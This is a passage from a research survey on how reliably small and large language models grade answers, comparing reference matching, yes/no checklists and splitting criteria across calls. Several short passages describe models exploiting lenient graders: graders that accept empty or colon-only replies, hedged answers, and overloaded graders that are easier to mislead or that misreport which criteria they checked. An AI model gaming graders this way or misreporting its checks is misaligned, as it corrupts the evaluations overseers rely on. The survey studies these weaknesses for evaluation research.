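The comparison has some gaps. Each grader gave zeros to between 38% and 40% of the answers, and many of those zeros were probably easy to assign. The human check covered only the largest grader. All the answers came from one model, so the rank correlations measure only whether graders put that model's answers in a similar order. A small grader might still rank different models differently than a large one would. Chandak and colleagues tested model rankings and found no significant changes across Qwen3-4B,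 Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek v3 as graders.

### Examination answers with and without the key

Lin tested longer and more varied answers, then removed parts of the rubric to see which part the weak graders needed. The 24 questions came from three Taiwanese national examinations in eight subjects, ranging from one-mark short answers to 25-mark essays. GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, read the published exam papers once and extracted the questions and rubrics, including official answers where the examining boards had released them. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 then answered the questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies. These six combinations of model and effort also graded all six sets of answers, and the blank and official answer sheets, three times each.

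Reasoning effort changed the quality of answers far more than it changed grading. Luna's answers rose from 0.790 of full marks at low effort to 0.934 at high effort, while Sonnet's stayed level. When the same models graded, effort changed the average mark by at most 0.006. Higher effort did make their grading more consistent. The standard deviation of the marks Luna gave the same answer fell from 0.080 at low effort to 0.038 at high effort.

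Strong graders gave nearly the same marks as weak ones. Lin had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 grade every sheet once, and their marks differed from the weak graders' average by 0.030 to 0.039 of full marks. That is within the range of 0.023 to 0.042 by which each weak grader differed from the average of the other five. The two cheapest configurations had an ICC of 0.913 with each other, and the two most expensive had 0.813. This doesn't establish that the expensive pair was worse, since the 95% confidence interval for all six weak graders ran from 0.815 to 0.966.

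In Lin's best-known result, the choice of grader explains 0.2% of the variation in marks and the answer explains 95.6%. The 0.2% measures only differences in overall leniency. If one grader is harsher than another on one answer but more lenient on the next, that difference counts toward the remaining 4.3%, so disagreement between graders accounts for about 4.5% of the variation. The answers also came from 24 questions that probably differed in difficulty, which adds to the total variation and makes the graders' share look smaller. The differences between graders' marks were also small, and they are easier to interpret than these percentages.

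The study found no bias towards longer answers or towards a model's own answers, though both are common in other kinds of grading. Longer answers to the same question did tend to score higher, probably because they covered more of what the rubric required, but Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's and earned almost the same average score (0.875 against 0.868). The study included only one model from each company, so it could easily have missed a bias towards a model's own answers.

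To find out what the rubrics contributed, Lin chose the 12 questions with the most detailed rubrics and had the six weak graders mark the answers again under two conditions. In one, they still had the official answer but not the criteria or the descriptions of each level. In the other, they saw only the question and the answer to grade.

| What the grader received | ICC | Change in average mark | Median spread between writers, relative to full rubric |
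|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer alone | 0.888 | +0.016 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 | 68% |

The criteria made little measurable difference when the grader had the official answer. They may have helped a little on individual answers, since the average gap between the highest and lowest grader rose from 0.122 to 0.145 of full marks without them. Removing the official answer hurt grading much more. The ICC fell sharply, marks rose, and the official answers themselves no longer earned full marks on average.

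The last column covers the five questions on which the writers' marks differed clearly. Losing the key affected these questions very differently. A mathematics question kept 108% of its original spread and a civics question kept 102%, because the graders could work out the answers themselves. On questions whose answers they could check only against the key, the spread fell to between 30% and 36%. The graders' reasoning effort also began to matter, because a grader's ability affects the marks again once it has to find the answer itself. Without the key, Luna's marks differed from the full-rubric average by 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

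Three of the 12 questions were writing tasks for which the boards had published no official answer, so the evidence about official answers comes mainly from the other nine. The essays' average marks stayed within 0.04 of one another under every condition, even with a 26-level rubric, so they did not distinguish the writers. The six essays may have been about equally good, or the graders may have been unable to tell which were better. The study had no human markers, who could have settled this.

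Lin also didn't test any very small models. Models with 1.7 billion or 4 billion parameters have done well at comparing short answers, but that doesn't show that they can award partial marks on a six-mark geography question. And since the best set of answers earned 93.4% of full marks, the study provides little evidence about whether weak graders can distinguish between two good sets.

### Wrong references and questions with several right answers

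Matching first requires a correct reference, and careful datasets contain few wrong ones. At least three people checked every question in *ListQA*, and when Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran later audited 481 of the reference answers, they found errors in 8 (1.7%), mostly because the questions were ambiguous. Older datasets can be much worse, because facts change. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran cite earlier work that found outdated answers for 24–64% of the time-sensitive questions in popular factual datasets.

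References can also be too narrow. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, describes a study that collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as false labels. Of these answers, 16.4% were correct, because either the reference had left out an acceptable answer or the checker had missed an equivalent one.

A grader does not always follow a wrong reference. *Judging Against the Reference* tested 13 graders by replacing correct references with false ones that contradicted what the grader had learned in training. Half of the replies matched the false reference and half gave the original answer. A grader that followed its instructions would accept the first half and reject the second. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about the score it would get by rejecting every reply.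 The graders' main error was rejecting replies that matched the false reference.

Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen 2.5 32B lost more accuracy than the 7B version on one dataset. Reasoning helped a lot. Qwen3 30B fell to 85.2% on the science questions with reasoning and to 49.3% without it. GPT-5 fell only slightly, from 97.6% to 95.3%.

A grader that ignores a wrong reference can reach the right verdict. But a grader that relies on its memory over the reference will also reject good answers when its memory is out of date, which is when it most needs the reference. It also can't catch a wrong reference that matches its own mistake. When the researchers replaced the reference with a wrong answer that the grader had given itself, it followed that reference almost perfectly. Two graders given the same wrong reference may therefore agree because both make that mistake, or disagree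 because only one does.

The second condition, that all correct answers are equivalent, excludes many questions. Chandak and colleagues used DeepSeek v3 to cut MMLU-Pro from 12,000 questions to the 5,500 that seemed answerable without the options. The two annotators then read 800 of these and kept the 493 they judged to be specific enough and to have a single answer. On GPQA-Diamond, they kept 126 of 198. The filtering removed many of MMLU-Pro's law, psychology and history questions, so the near-human agreement applies mostly to technical subjects with definite answers. The researchers suggest listing several accepted answers where a question allows them. Such lists become impractical for tasks such as translation or summarisation, where a rubric without a reference may work better.

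### Good replies rejected and bad ones accepted

Even when both conditions hold, the grader still has to recognise a match. Fixed rules take the least computation, but they tend to reject correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers in mathematics are right at least 99% of the time when they accept an answer, but they accept only 86–93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept 35–58%. Results also depend heavily on settings that papers seldom report. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) reports that acceptance of answers in scientific notation ranged from 0% to 100% across configurations, and that two configurations of the same software library gave different verdicts on 49.9% of identical inputs. For one checker, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers it should have handled.

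A small language model avoids many of these errors. *Grading the Grader* (Zheng and Hsu, 2026) compared both approaches on 153 numerical answers from an AI system for data analysis, 72 of which were correct. A rule that took the last number in the output recognised 19 of the 72. A better program that looked for the passage most closely related to the question recognised 62. Passing its rejections to GPT-4o-mini raised the total to 70. None of these methods accepted any of the 81 wrong answers, though with a sample that small, the true false-acceptance rate could still be nearly 4%.

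Those results depended on the system stating its answer clearly, which a small grader may need as much as it needs a reference. When the system's output contained no usable number or too many, the researchers asked it to reply with a single number. Without this step, the combination of program and model recognised only 25 of the 72, because many first replies had no final answer that the program or the model could find.

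Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a similar gap between rules and models on short factual questions. Each reply could be correct, wrong or an abstention. On 240 randomly chosen replies, Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed with carefully checked labels 97.1% of the time, the smaller gpt-oss-20b 95.4%, and a rule that looked for accepted names and abstention phrases 83.8%. Moon also examined 60 replies on which the rule and the Qwen model disagreed. The model was right on 86.7% of them and the rule on 10%.

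Some disagreements come from an unclear standard. *AutoVerifier* (2026) points out that equivalence can depend on unstated assumptions, such as how closely two numbers must agree. Chandak and colleagues allowed an error of 1%, while Zheng and Hsu's model grader allowed 3%, so a reply that was 2% off would fail in the first study and pass in the second. A relative tolerance can also be wrong for the question. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, which would be harmless for a distance in metres but wrong for an exact count. A larger grader can't resolve this without information about the intended tolerance.

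A reply can also contain the reference without giving it as the answer. For example, a model might say that the orbiter failed because of either a mix-up between pound-force seconds and newton-seconds or a fuel leak, which includes the right cause but doesn't commit to it. The grading instructions that Chandak and colleagues used allow a reply to include other possible answers as long as it covers the reference, and the researchers did not test whether a model could exploit this. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that less capable graders may accept wrong replies that are very long, but doesn't measure how often. Zheng and Hsu's rule-based grader passed none of the wrong answers in their data, even though it could accept any of up to three numbers from the relevant passage.

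Matching item by item gives some protection, because each extra answer lowers the score. One model in *ListQA* named all four Academy Awards that *All Quiet on the Western Front* won, plus one it didn't win, and scored 0.89. A grader that checked only for the four correct awards would have given it full marks.

Some graders, surprisingly, accept replies that contain no answer. Gupta and Joshi report tests in which the reply was a single symbol, such as a colon, or a generic opening to a piece of reasoning. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6% of these and Qwen2.5 72B accepted 66.8%, though both are large models, while GPT-4o accepted 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%. Classifiers trained to output a score rather than text were much less likely to accept such replies. High agreement on ordinary replies doesn't reveal this weakness, because ordinary replies at least attempt an answer. The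 weakness matters most when a model is trained against the grader and can learn which replies it wrongly accepts.

A small grader can also make mistakes when nothing is trying to fool it. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) had Qwen3-14B grade its own answers to questions about old conversations. After discovering that it had marked four explicit non-answers as correct, they had a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Terra, grade everything again, with a second model settling some difficult cases. This changed 94 of the 872 grades they could settle. Of those changes, 84 were from incorrect to correct, so the small grader's usual mistake was to reject good answers.

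Other graders err mostly in the opposite direction. Gupta and Joshi cite a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a 500-problem subset of MATH, far worse than the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did on that benchmark's hardest problems. The two studies used different graders and replies, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that framing the task as matching doesn't guarantee accurate grading. Anyone using a small grader this way would need to check a sample of both its acceptances and its rejections on the kind of replies it will grade.

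## Do yes/no checklists make different graders agree?

Many tasks, such as summarising an article or giving advice, have no single correct answer for a grader to match. For these tasks, developers often replace a rating scale with a checklist. Two graders who would give the orbiter reply an 8 and a 5 should at least agree on whether it names both units. In most studies that measured agreement, a checklist raised it, but the smallest models gained least and the verdicts did not always improve. When a reference answer exists, the criteria may add little, as Lin found with official examination answers.

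### From criteria to a score

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical way to make a checklist. People first choose the qualities they want to grade and divide each into parts. For the orbiter reply, one quality might be how well it explains the loss, with correctness and detail as its parts. People then write a few seed questions, such as "Does the reply blame a mismatch of units?", worded so that "yes" always counts in the reply's favour.

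A language model expands this list by adding questions about other aspects of the same quality ("Does the reply mention that NASA's own checks failed to catch the mismatch?") and more detailed versions of the seed questions ("Does the reply name both units?"). A model then filters the questions. It should remove "Does the reply attribute the loss to a units error?", which repeats a seed question, and "Does the reply discuss altitude?", because a "yes" doesn't make the reply better.

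For news summaries, Lee and colleagues started with 15 seed questions. GPT-4o added 107 and filtering removed 9, which left 113 questions covering four qualities. The extra questions raised the average correlation with human ratings only from 0.46 to 0.48.

The last step is to freeze the list, so every grader answers the same questions about every reply. If each grader wrote its own questions, two graders could give different scores just because they asked about different things.

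The simplest score is the share of "yes" answers. A more general version gives each question i a weight w and each answer a value v, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

score = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The orbiter reply gets a yes on three of the four questions in the earlier checklist, so it scores 0.75 with equal weights. With weights of 3, 2, 1 and 1, it scores 6/7, or 0.86. Adding a fifth question to cover the false altitude, "Does the reply avoid false statements about the flight path?", with a weight of 3 lowers that score to 6/10, or 0.60.

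### Twelve graders with and without a checklist

Lee and colleagues tested 12 models as graders, ranging from open models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4 Turbo. They used two datasets that people had already rated: SummEval, which has 1,600 summaries of news articles, and Topical-Chat, which has replies from conversations. In the baseline method, G-Eval, the models rated qualities such as coherence on a scale, from 1 to 5 for the summaries. The table shows Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among multiple graders, for the baseline ratings and for the yes/no checklist answers.

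| Graders | Summaries, ratings | Summaries, checklist | Conversations, ratings | Conversations, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Large open models (70–123 billion parameters) | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Medium open models (22–32 billion) | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Small open models (7–9 billion) | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| GPT models | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

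The paper's abstract gives a larger gain of 0.45. This matches the average rise in Krippendorff's alpha across both datasets and all the groups of graders, but the baseline's alpha values are hard to trust. Alpha and Fleiss' kappa should be almost equal for yes/no verdicts, and with the checklist they are. The baseline also used yes/no verdicts for one quality in Topical-Chat, groundedness (whether a reply draws on the fact supplied with the conversation), but there the large models had a kappa of 0.73 and an alpha of 0.003. Kappa is the safer measure here. For all 12 graders, it was higher with the checklist by 0.29 on summaries and 0.11 on conversations.

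Part of this gain comes from having two possible answers instead of five. To find out how much, Lee and colleagues converted the baseline ratings to "high" or "low". Across all 12 graders, this raised kappa on the summaries from 0.19 to 0.28, still far below the checklist's 0.48. For the small models, it raised kappa from 0.10 to 0.20, close to the checklist's 0.24, and on conversations there was no clear gap between the converted ratings and the checklist. For the weakest graders, most of the gain therefore seems to come from the answer format rather than the more specific questions.

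These figures describe agreement within each group and across all 12 models, so they don't show how closely a small grader agrees with a large one. But the study also found that the graders' average Spearman correlation with human ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.48 on summaries and from 0.43 to 0.56 on conversations, while its variance across graders fell by about 80% on both. In some cases, weak graders nearly caught up with strong ones. On summaries, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.24 to 0.41, while Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Small graders can improve while still disagreeing on individual questions, because each score averages 20 to 35 answers and some of the errors cancel out.

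Higher agreement among graders didn't always mean a closer match with human ratings. On the summaries, the checklist produced its highest agreement on relevance, where kappa for all 12 graders rose from 0.24 to 0.76. Yet 9 of the 12 graders correlated less well with human ratings of relevance when they used the checklist than when they used the rating scale. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.42.

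The way kappa is calculated may explain some of this. Suppose every grader answers "yes" to an easy question and "no" to a demanding one for every summary. If kappa is calculated over both questions together, it shows perfect agreement, even though the answers don't distinguish good summaries from bad ones.

People also agreed with each other less than the models did. Three people who applied the relevance checklist to 100 summaries had a kappa of 0.53, while the three large models had a kappa of 0.88 on the same questions over the full dataset. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that the models share an interpretation of the questions that some people don't.

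### When a strong model writes the questions

The previous checklists used the same questions for every summary. In *RocketEval* (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o instead wrote 5 to 10 questions for each user request, and small models answered them one at a time. In one example, a user asks for the date of the 15th day after Christmas in 2024, and one question is whether the response includes "Jan 9 2025". That question contains the answer, so it helps a weak grader as a reference answer would.

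Small models were very unsteady even on yes/no questions. When Wei and colleagues sampled three answers to each question, Qwen2 1.5B contradicted itself on more than half of the questions. To limit the effect, they used the probabilities that the model assigned to the two words instead of the word it produced:

p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Suppose a grader's values for the four orbiter questions are 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.20. The fraction of values above one half is 0.75, and the average is 0.66. If the third value drops to 0.45, the fraction falls to 0.50, but the average only to 0.63. When a grader is nearly split between "yes" and "no", a small shift can therefore change the average much less than the fraction.

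In the study's best-known result, a ranking of 12 models by Gemma 2 2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, had a Spearman correlation of 0.965 with a ranking based on human preferences. Gemma graded the models' responses to 1,024 real user requests in a benchmark called WildBench, and the human ranking came from votes on Chatbot Arena. The two rankings disagreed on the order of 4 of the 66 pairs of models (a Kendall's tau of 0.879), compared with 3 pairs when GPT-4o graded without a checklist.

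Gemma was much less reliable on single verdicts. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, Wei and colleagues compared graders' verdicts with those of people who had chosen the better of two responses or called a tie. Gemma matched the human verdict 57.9% of the time. People agreed with each other 64.7% of the time, and random choice would match the human verdict 33.3% of the time.

| Grader | Method | Match with people on single verdicts | Correlation with the Arena ranking |
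|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Written analysis, then a score | 66.6% | 0.979 |
| Llama 3 8B | Written analysis, then a score | 55.6% | 0.923 |
| | Six fixed questions | 46.9% | 0.972 |
| | Checklist for each request | 63.8% | 0.979 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Written analysis, then a score | 37.9% | 0.818 |
| | Six fixed questions | 43.9% | 0.867 |
| | Checklist for each request | 57.9% | 0.965 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Written analysis, then a score | 32.6% | 0.133 |
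| | Six fixed questions | 36.5% | −0.357 |
| | Checklist for each request | 33.6% | −0.357 |

Good rankings are weak evidence of accurate single verdicts. With six fixed questions about general qualities such as helpfulness and depth, Llama 3 8B matched people less often than it did without a checklist, but it ranked the models better. Random errors average out in a ranking, so the 0.965 is good evidence that Gemma can compare models over a large benchmark, but not that developers can rely on it to accept or reject a single response.

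The results with fixed questions also show that yes/no answers alone were not enough. Both of the larger models in the table that used checklists did far better on single verdicts when the questions were specific to the request, so much of the benefit probably came from the content of GPT-4o's questions. The benefit did not extend to graders as small as Llama 3.2 1B, which remained close to random choice and ranked the models partly in reverse.

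Wei and colleagues then used existing scores from people or strong models to learn how much weight to give each question. They blended the learned score with the plain average, giving the learned score more weight when the existing scores for a request were well spread out. This left Gemma's correlation at 0.965 and slightly lowered its agreement with people on single verdicts, to 57.3%. Llama 3.2 1B's correlation rose from −0.357 to 0.846, but it still matched only 41.9% of single verdicts. A learned formula can apparently make a poor grader's answers somewhat useful even when their plain average is misleading.

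A weak grader can adopt the strong model's opinions along with its knowledge. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues gave graders GPT-4o's written analysis of each response before they scored it. Agreement between Qwen2 1.5B and GPT-4o rose from 36.4% to 70.3%, above the 60.7% between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Qwen's agreement with Claude rose only to 58.2%. Part of the 70.3% must come from adopting GPT-4o's particular judgments, so agreement with people is better evidence of quality than agreement with the model that wrote the checklist.

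### Frozen questions and learned scores

Unanswered research questions are harder to grade because even a strong model can't supply the answer. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, collected 12,553 of them from biomedicine and had a strong model write five to eight weighted criteria for each. The criteria specify what a reply must mention, support with evidence, describe as uncertain, or avoid claiming. One question is whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease. A good reply must say that no such treatment has entered clinical trials for the disease, and must not present one as proven.

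When these checklists replaced free-form scores on a few abstract qualities, the Spearman correlation between model graders rose from 0.35 to 0.82. Jeong attributes the gain to freezing the criteria before grading. But the new method also made the criteria specific to each question, weighted them, and limited each verdict to met, partly met or not met. Isolating the effect of freezing would require a comparison with checklists that each grader wrote for itself.

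The 0.82 is also a correlation between model graders, and Jeong has left the comparison with human experts for later work. In a separate part of the study, two models judged whether cited papers supported the claims attached to them, and their verdicts had a kappa of 0.755. In a preliminary check by a non-expert, kappa with the models was only 0.29 and 0.51. That task didn't use the checklist, but it shows that two models can agree with each other much more than with a person.

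Freezing a checklist also preserves its mistakes. Jeong used model-written reference answers as background for drafting the criteria. These answers cited real papers, but about 74% of those papers didn't support the claims. The criteria therefore test whether a reply provides genuine supporting evidence and don't require it to match the reference's citations.

Nguyen and Ghose (2026), in *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, did not revise their questions after writing them, but changed how the answers become a score. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to write 16 to 24 yes/no questions for each of the four qualities in SummEval, then had four large proprietary models answer them five times. They trained a set of decision trees to predict the average human rating from the pattern of answers, instead of counting the "yes" answers. The trees can learn, for example, that failing one question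 matters only when the summary also fails another.

The researchers measured agreement by converting ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracting the average difference between two graders from 1. Agreement rose from 0.84 with direct ratings to 0.96 with the learned scores. On the original five-point scale, the average difference fell from 0.64 to 0.16 points. Agreement stayed high when the researchers left one model's answers out of training, so a developer might be able to switch graders without retraining the trees.

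This measure doesn't correct for chance. A formula that gave every summary the average human rating would achieve perfect agreement, and training to minimise prediction error tends to pull scores towards that average. Nguyen and Ghose therefore say agreement should be read together with accuracy. The learned scores had the smallest error against human ratings on all four qualities. But the baseline ratings didn't go through a similar learned correction, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the checklist.

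On coherence, the plain share of "yes" answers had a larger error than direct ratings. Someone who needs a score to mean the same as a human rating of 4 may therefore need a learned formula. Such a formula seems less useful for ranking texts. When Lee and colleagues learned a weight for each question from 20% of the summaries, most graders' correlations with human ratings stayed the same or fell.

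### Checklists that made little difference

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, found much weaker benefits. They tested eight graders, from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4o, with six ways of generating checklists. The graders chose the better response in each of 885 pairs and, in a separate task, rated 250 responses from 1 to 5. The study measured how well the graders matched human labels, so it doesn't show whether checklists made them agree more with one another.

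The researchers suspected that graders need a checklist only on hard cases. They had each grader judge each response or pair of responses ten times without a checklist, and applied the checklist only if the verdicts varied by more than a set amount. For pairs, this selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of grader and checklist type, and several graders did better than they had with checklists for every pair or for none. For ratings, it made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations.

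Checklists generally helped more on pairs than on ratings. On pairs, six of the eight graders did worst with no checklist. On ratings, half of the graders did worst with the basic generated checklist, while several did best with more detailed or revised versions. No method of generating checklists was best for every grader.

Furuhashi and colleagues' results may differ from those of the other studies partly because of how the answers were used. In their experiments, a grader went through the questions and then gave its final verdict, whereas Lee and Wei and their colleagues calculated the score from the answers. When graders choose the final score themselves, one can give a 3 and another a 4 even if both answered every question alike.

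The human ratings were also a poor standard. Human raters' scores correlated at only 0.353 on the easier tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones, while the people who labelled the pairs agreed more than 90% of the time. With 250 responses and ratings this noisy, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Furuhashi and colleagues also removed questions one at a time to see which helped Qwen2.5 7B match people. In checklists that had made its scores worse, removing a question improved the match about 40% of the time, though usually only slightly. The researchers read a sample of these harmful questions and considered over 85% of them usable. Of the usable ones, 77% overlapped with questions that people had written for the same tasks.

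Having people write the questions may therefore not solve the problem. In a comparison of 116 human-written and 158 generated questions, more than half appeared in both sets. People added more questions about the format of the response, while the model added considerations that the task hadn't stated. A sensible question can lower agreement with human ratings if the raters didn't consider it or gave it less weight. It is then hard to say whether the checklist or the ratings should change.

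### Questions that graders interpret differently

A question's subject affects agreement between graders more clearly than its author does. In *Autorubric*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judged reports from three AI research systems against 931 criteria written by AI researchers. They gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14–15% of those that required a list of items or depth. These figures are rough because the categories overlap and are based on keywords, but they fit with Xie and colleagues' finding that most disputed verdicts concern qualities such as completeness.

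The question "Does the reply name both units?" leaves little to interpret, because a grader can point to the words and few cases fall between a clear "yes" and a clear "no". "Does the reply explain the cause clearly?" has the same two answers, but each grader has to decide how clear the explanation must be to get a "yes". A yes/no question like this still requires a judgment of degree, and it doesn't specify where the cut-off should be.

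Differences in cut-offs may explain why Gemini scored all three systems 0.04 to 0.15 higher than Claude did, on a scale from 0 to 1. A pass mark set with one grader therefore wouldn't work with the other. Gemini ranked the systems in the same order as Claude at a fifth to a sixth of the cost, according to *Autorubric*, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant only in Claude's scores.

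Even factual questions can be ambiguous. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026), five models applied a checklist of 21 yes/no questions to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder. The questions ask whether a paper reports particular details of its statistical methods, and experts had already answered them. The models often disagreed with the experts on vague questions and on conditional ones, such as an "if so" follow-up. A question that combines two requirements can also divide graders. If a study identified the factors that might distort its results but didn't adjust for them, a grader who considers only the first half of "Were confounders identified and controlled for?" might answer yes, while one who considers both halves would answer no.

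On one yes/no question, the models matched the experts only about 10% of the time. Random guessing would have done better, so the models must have shared a reading of the question that differed from the experts'. Two graders that each match the experts 10% of the time can differ from each other on at most 20% of the answers, so the models agreed with one another at least 80% of the time on average, usually on an answer the experts hadn't given. Someone who compared only the models would have thought this was one of the clearest questions on the list. Rewording the ambiguous questions later brought the models' answers closer to the experts'.

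### Two answers or several levels

A single yes/no question might do as well as a checklist if yes/no answers were the main reason for the gains. The two can be compared in Lee and colleagues' groundedness ratings, where the baseline already asked for one yes/no verdict. Kappa for all 12 graders was 0.44 with the single question and 0.40 with the 26-question checklist. For the large models, it was 0.73 with the single question and 0.63 with the checklist. On two other sets of summaries, where the baseline gave a yes/no verdict on factual consistency, the checklist raised kappa by only 0.05 and 0.06. The study's largest gains came from replacing five-point ratings, so splitting a quality into many questions may help less when graders already have a clear yes/no question.

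A rating scale with several levels holds information that a yes/no answer loses. On poor replies in Topical-Chat, strict yes/no questions about groundedness often produced uniformly low scores, while the baseline was better at separating bad replies from worse ones. Lee and colleagues also expect yes/no answers to work less well on long texts, where one half can be coherent and the other confused.

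Graders disagree more on multi-level scales than on yes/no questions, but much of the disagreement is small. *Autorubric* tested graders on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with known labels. Gemini 3 Flash matched the label 87% of the time on a yes/no question about factual accuracy. On four qualities rated on a scale, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched the label exactly only 38–58% of the time but was within one level 85–93% of the time. These results can't show which format is more reliable, because the only yes/no question was also the only one about facts.

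The choice of grader mattered more than the rest of the setup in these tests. On 80 of the conversations, with one criterion per call, average kappa with the labels was 0.68 for Gemini, 0.46 for GPT-5.4 nano and about 0 for Llama 3.1 8B. Adding examples, reordering the answer options and taking a majority of several runs all left Llama's kappa near 0. Llama had gained more than most from the summary checklist, so a small grader's success on one set of narrow questions is little evidence that it can handle another.

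## How many checks can one grader make at once?

Answering 100 checklist questions in one call is a different task from answering one, even if each one is easy. Decision load, the number of verdicts per call, is separate from compute, the amount of processing a grader can use. Suppose a grader may write 10,000 tokens about 100 criteria in a single call. Splitting this into ten calls, each with ten criteria and 1,000 tokens, leaves the total and the 100 tokens per criterion unchanged, but the grader only has to keep ten questions apart at a time. In the single call, it could examine a few criteria closely and guess the rest.

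Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, set out to vary load while holding compute fixed. Sharding is their name for dividing the criteria among calls. Every call still includes the whole submission, so the grader doesn't lose any context. With the numbers above, their four arrangements would look like this:

| Arrangement | Calls | Criteria per call | Tokens per call | Total tokens |
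|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One call, full budget | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Repeated whole gradings | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Divided | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Divided grading could beat a plain single call because it uses more compute or because it combines several opinions. Comparing it with a single call given the full budget tests the first explanation, and comparing it with repeated gradings that each cover every check tests the second. If divided grading beats both, the most likely cause is that each call has fewer checks to make.

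### Grading research replications

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch. It broke each replication into pass/fail criteria, each meant to take an expert under 15 minutes to check. It also introduced JudgeEval, a set of expert verdicts on attempts at five papers, to test automated graders.

Akinwande and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 grade one of these attempts on up to 116 criteria. The table shows the model's kappa with the expert verdicts. Divided grading used one criterion per call.

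| Criteria to grade | Divided | One call, full budget | Lead of divided over full budget | One call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.748 | 0.708 | 0.040 | 0.631 |
| 16 | 0.731 | 0.691 | 0.040 | 0.671 |
| 32 | 0.757 | 0.636 | 0.121 | 0.569 |
| 64 | 0.746 | 0.632 | 0.114 | 0.599 |
| 116 | 0.789 | 0.598 | 0.191 | 0.604 |

Dividing the criteria helped most when there were 116 of them, where the larger budget made no difference to the single call. But the plain single call was already well behind divided grading at eight criteria and lost little more after that. The full-budget call lost much more, falling from 0.708 to 0.598. Divided grading always checked one criterion per call, so its rise to 0.789 can't be an effect of load and probably reflects which criteria each sample contained.

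The budgets were also less equal than the design suggests. On PaperBench, the full-budget call was limited to 8,000 tokens, or about 69 per criterion at the highest load, while each of the 116 separate calls was allowed 1,500. The separate calls probably used little of that, since they only had to return a short verdict, but the experiment doesn't show how a single call would perform with their combined limit of 174,000 tokens.

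Across a broader sample of four PaperBench submissions, Opus 4.8 grading in groups of four beat the full-budget call by 0.098 on average (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.143), about half the gap in the table's last row. On one submission with 174 criteria, dividing the criteria raised the kappa of the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.046 to 0.165, still close to chance.

Akinwande and colleagues do not report a separate PaperBench score for repeated whole gradings. In a related test with Sonnet 4.6, dividing the criteria into groups of four raised kappa from 0.561 to 0.738. Repeating those gradings and taking the majority raised it only to 0.750. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered study of essay grading, likewise found that averaging repeated calls made scores more stable but no more accurate. Scoring each quality in a separate call halved the halo effect, in which one general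 impression influences every score.

To study overloaded calls, Akinwande and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.6 to cite its evidence and state which criteria it had checked. With 174 criteria in one call, it reported checking only 16% of them and rejected 74% of the criteria that experts had marked as met. On the submission with 116 criteria, it reported checking all of them, yet dividing them still improved its verdicts. A grader's account of what it checked is therefore not a reliable test for overload. The study also found that overload can make graders easier to mislead, and that dividing the criteria reduces this weakness.

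When the list of criteria is short, a better-organised single call can replace splitting the list across several calls. In the table method, the grader fills in a table with a supporting quotation and a verdict for each criterion. With 16 criteria, Opus 4.8 reached a kappa of 0.671 with the table and 0.690 in groups of four. With 116 criteria, it reached 0.570 with the table and 0.743 in groups of four.

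### Weak graders with shorter lists

The same experiment shows how far a lower load can make up for a weaker model. Two further datasets supplied expert verdicts. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides practising lawyers' rubric scores for 30 legal tasks. Akinwande and colleagues used 13 of these and included the full contracts, with a median length of 34,000 tokens. *ROBoto2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) provides expert assessments of clinical trials in children, with 22 standard questions about possible bias in each trial.

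The table shows kappa with the experts. Divided grading used groups of four for the legal work and one question per call for the clinical trials.

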